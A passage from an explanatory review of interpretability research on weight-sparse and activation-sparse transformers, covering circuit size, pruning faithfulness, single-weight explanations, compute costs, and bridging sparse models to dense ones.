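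The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also made the full model close a flat list twice by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it. These results are stronger evidence than the circuit's small size, because they predicted the errors from the circuit and then found them in the full model.

The researchers chose their circuits by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. Even among these, the bracket circuit is much less self-contained than the quotation circuit. Its main parts have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the simplified description leaves out have another 1,217.

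### Circuit size, loss and compute

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on ordinary training text and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Making the weights sparser without changing the model's total size shrank the circuits further but raised the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant lowered the loss and shrank the circuits. Training for longer also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

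The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion on the circuits that can skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues found that skipping zeros was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Better software could narrow the gap, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

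### Does pruning find the real computation?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. Drori also found that the pruned circuits often didn't match what the full model was doing.

In one nonsense task, the right next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, while the real task of choosing "she" or "he" needed about 10 nodes. Pruning had apparently assembled a new computation from the model's parts.

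Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could predict the pronoun by matching the first name's gender, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender, which is the wrong rule. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, where the wrong rule fails, so it must have been using the correct rule. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss found only the wrong rule.

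Normalization makes this kind of cheating easier. Removing most nodes shortens the residual vector, so the final normalization layer magnifies whatever is left. A few nodes that barely affect the full model's answer can then determine the pruned model's answer. When Drori fixed the normalization scales at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The experiments also replaced removed nodes with zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. The successful predictions about brackets don't depend on pruning being faithful, since Gao and colleagues confirmed them in the unpruned model. The 16-fold difference is less certain, because pruning might produce unfaithful circuits more easily in one kind of model than in the other. A comment on Drori's post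 suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded nodes to ablate.

### Explaining single weights

Researchers can also compare sparse and dense models without pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a rule for when each weight matters, such as "near words for speaking".

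Let L₀ be the normal loss, L₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L₂ the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. The rule's recovery is

(L₁ − L₂)/(L₁ − L₀).

A weight counts as explained if recovery is at least 75%, restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens. The table gives the share of nonzero feed-forward weights that met these criteria on text the rule's author had not seen. The last column includes only weights that met them reliably across ten samples of text.

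| Model | Explained on new text | Explained reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap supports sparse training, and this evidence doesn't depend on pruned circuits. Part of the gap may arise because single weights have larger effects in sparse models, which are easier to measure. Even in the best model, at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

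### Limiting how many neurons are active

Developers can also restrict activations and leave the weights dense. The simplest way is to add a penalty on activation size to the training loss. But as with sparse autoencoders, a ReLU network could lower this penalty just by rescaling its weights. Limiting the number of active neurons avoids this problem.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this in a five-layer model with a 256-dimensional residual stream, trained on children's stories. Each feed-forward network keeps its K largest activations and sets the others to zero. They scored readability by having a language model describe each of 100 neurons from its strongest activations. The language model then used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active on other texts, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

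| Model | Neurons per layer | Active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | No limit | 56.5% |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 60.5% |
| Dense | 8,192 | No limit | 66.7% |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

The neurons also gave small circuits. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons could reproduce at least 95% of the probability of the model's prediction, and the median was 12 neurons.

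Across 35 models, the loss roughly followed

1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons per residual coordinate. Reducing K from 64 to 8 therefore raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase.

At equal loss, the increase in computation is larger because the sparse model in the table needs eight times as many neurons as the dense one. It must compute the inputs to all 8,192 neurons to find the eight largest, but software could skip the output weights of the other neurons. The feed-forward networks would then need about four times as much arithmetic as the dense model's. This increase is far smaller than the one from sparse weights, but the model is tiny and its training text is very simple.

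Neurons in this model can be used to check the accuracy of other tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer's output, along with a transcoder, a similar network that predicts the output from the layer's input. They compared each neuron's true output direction with the closest direction each tool had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder, even though both had the correct number of features.

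### Do more monosemantic models perform worse?

The studies cited in *Unboxing the Black Box* disagree about whether monosemantic neurons are associated with better or worse performance. Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that both can be true, depending on whether researchers vary the model's size or limit how many of its neurons can be active. Among their dense models, those with more neurons had a lower loss and somewhat higher readability scores, though the uncertainty ranges of neighbouring scores overlap. At a fixed width, limiting the number of active neurons made them much more readable but raised the loss.

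Gao and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Sparser weights made a model of a given size perform worse, while a wider model could improve both performance and interpretability. Elhage and colleagues' first SoLU models likewise performed like smaller ordinary models. Bricken and colleagues' example of a polysemantic neuron with the lowest possible loss explains why, since a model with too few neurons can perform better when each one represents several features. Forcing neurons to be monosemantic therefore worsens performance at a given size, though developers can recover some of that performance with a larger model. None of these experiments shows that monosemantic neurons themselves improve performance.

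### Adding sparsity after pretraining

Starting from a finished model avoids having to train a readable one from scratch. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) put a gate on each connection between two tokens in an attention head. The gate opens with probability sigmoid(q · k), where q and k are the tokens' query and key. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the loss at or below a target.

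| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, and OLMo largely kept its scores on standard tasks. Circuits needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between components. The gates act after softmax, so a head can add nothing by closing them all, which should remove the need for an attention sink.

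Draye and colleagues describe this as sparsity without loss of performance, which slightly overstates the result, because an increase of 0.04 is close to the 0.05 that Heimersheim considered significant when removing LayerNorm. Still, the increase is small, and the model, with 7 billion parameters, is the largest discussed here that researchers made more readable as a whole. The method makes it easier to see which tokens exchange information, but it doesn't make the neurons more readable.

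*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the weight matrices of an existing model. It approximates a matrix W as AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit with few inputs and outputs, which an inspector can switch off separately. The method chooses A and B to minimise the error on the model's own activations.

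Yan and colleagues tested this on single matrices in models up to Qwen3.5-27B. At equal loss, circuits needed fewer edges than with transcoders, and fitting the factors took less than 1% of the data. Replacing many matrices at once is harder because the errors accumulate. They did this only for GPT-2 Small, replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices and then retraining the remaining nonzero entries.

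Deleting weights from a finished model does not seem to produce small, readable circuits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026), vision transformers that lost 70% of their weights stayed within a few points of their original accuracy after further training, while those that lost 90% dropped about 20 points. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separated groups. But the circuits for recognizing one class of image took up 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the main pruned models. These circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

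Zhang's result also raises the possibility that sparse models score well on Gao and colleagues' measure, which counts edges, simply because each node has fewer edges. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks, so this can't be the whole explanation. It may matter that Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity during training, when the model could still reorganize its computation, though no experiment here isolates the effect of timing.

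### Complex behaviour

Closing a quotation mark is very different from the behaviour that worries safety researchers. In a comment on leogao's 2025 post announcing the OpenAI work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve much more than two neurons and two attention coordinates.

Gao and colleagues accept much of this. Even if everything goes well, they expect circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, and think people may need AI systems to interpret them. They also think some behaviour may have no simple description. They hope that small and large models share common patterns, so that studying readable models would teach inspectors what to look for in large ones. The bracket error that also appeared in dense models is a modest example, though two models can make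 the same error for different reasons.

### Readable stand-ins for deployed models

If the readable model isn't the one people use, an inspector may learn how the wrong model works. Gao and colleagues tried to deal with this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Small networks called bridges translate activations between the two before every attention module and feed-forward network. Training penalises poor translations. It also runs computations that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalises them when their predictions differ from the dense model's.

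The researchers tested this on two four-layer models, one sparse and one dense. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed one coordinate of the sparse model to the value it would have for a single mark. When they translated this change into the dense model, the probability that it would close the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, which tried to make the dense model treat "return True" like "while True", had a weaker effect.

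These tests show that the two models represent some information in corresponding ways, but they don't establish that the models compute it by the same steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes this problem in a related method, which replaces feed-forward networks with sparse features. In a toy model with a known circuit, the replacement matched the original's outputs but wrongly represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. Bridges should make this kind of error less likely because the models have to agree at every layer, though a single layer could still reach the same result differently. An inspector should therefore test any finding on the deployed model, as with the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm.

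### Satisfying the measure while hiding structure

Training a model to look readable may shift its complexity somewhere the readability measure doesn't cover. This probably happened in SoLU models, through overlapping features that passed through LayerNorm. Barez and colleagues see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, as weight-sparse training does, instead of one layer.

Making weights sparse may move some of a model's complexity from its connections into the exact sizes of its activations. Gao and colleagues tested whether they could replace each node's activation with one of just two values, "on" and "off", without hurting performance on the task. The results were noisy, but sparser weights generally made this harder, even though they made circuits smaller. The bracket circuit, for example, stores the depth of a list in the size of a single number.

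One reply is that training never optimizes circuit size directly, so it is less likely to produce a model whose circuits are small but not readable. Researchers can also judge a model by tests that played no part in its design. The sparse models did well on one such test, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights, which is some evidence that they really are readable.

### What developers have to gain

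Removing outlier dimensions can save developers money when they run models in low precision, so they have a reason to do it whether or not it helps inspectors. But they have a financial incentive not to train for readable circuits, since they would pay far more for a model that is no more capable.

The OpenAI team's post announcing the work says the method will probably never be used to pretrain frontier models directly. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the cost "terrible" and says the team accepts the need for special pretraining as a downside in return for clean circuits.

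Gao and colleagues instead propose narrower uses. Researchers could build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and study the patterns in them. Or they could bridge a sparse model to a frontier model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than covering everything the frontier model does.

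Methods that need no special training weaken the case for accepting even that much of a drawback. Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons in an ordinary Llama model. But the commenter on Drori's post also suspects, without having checked, that recent work on neurons has the same problem as pruned circuits, in which ablating many nodes at once lets a search find almost any result it is optimized for. If so, developers would have more reason to train models for readability, provided that the resulting circuits pass the stricter tests.
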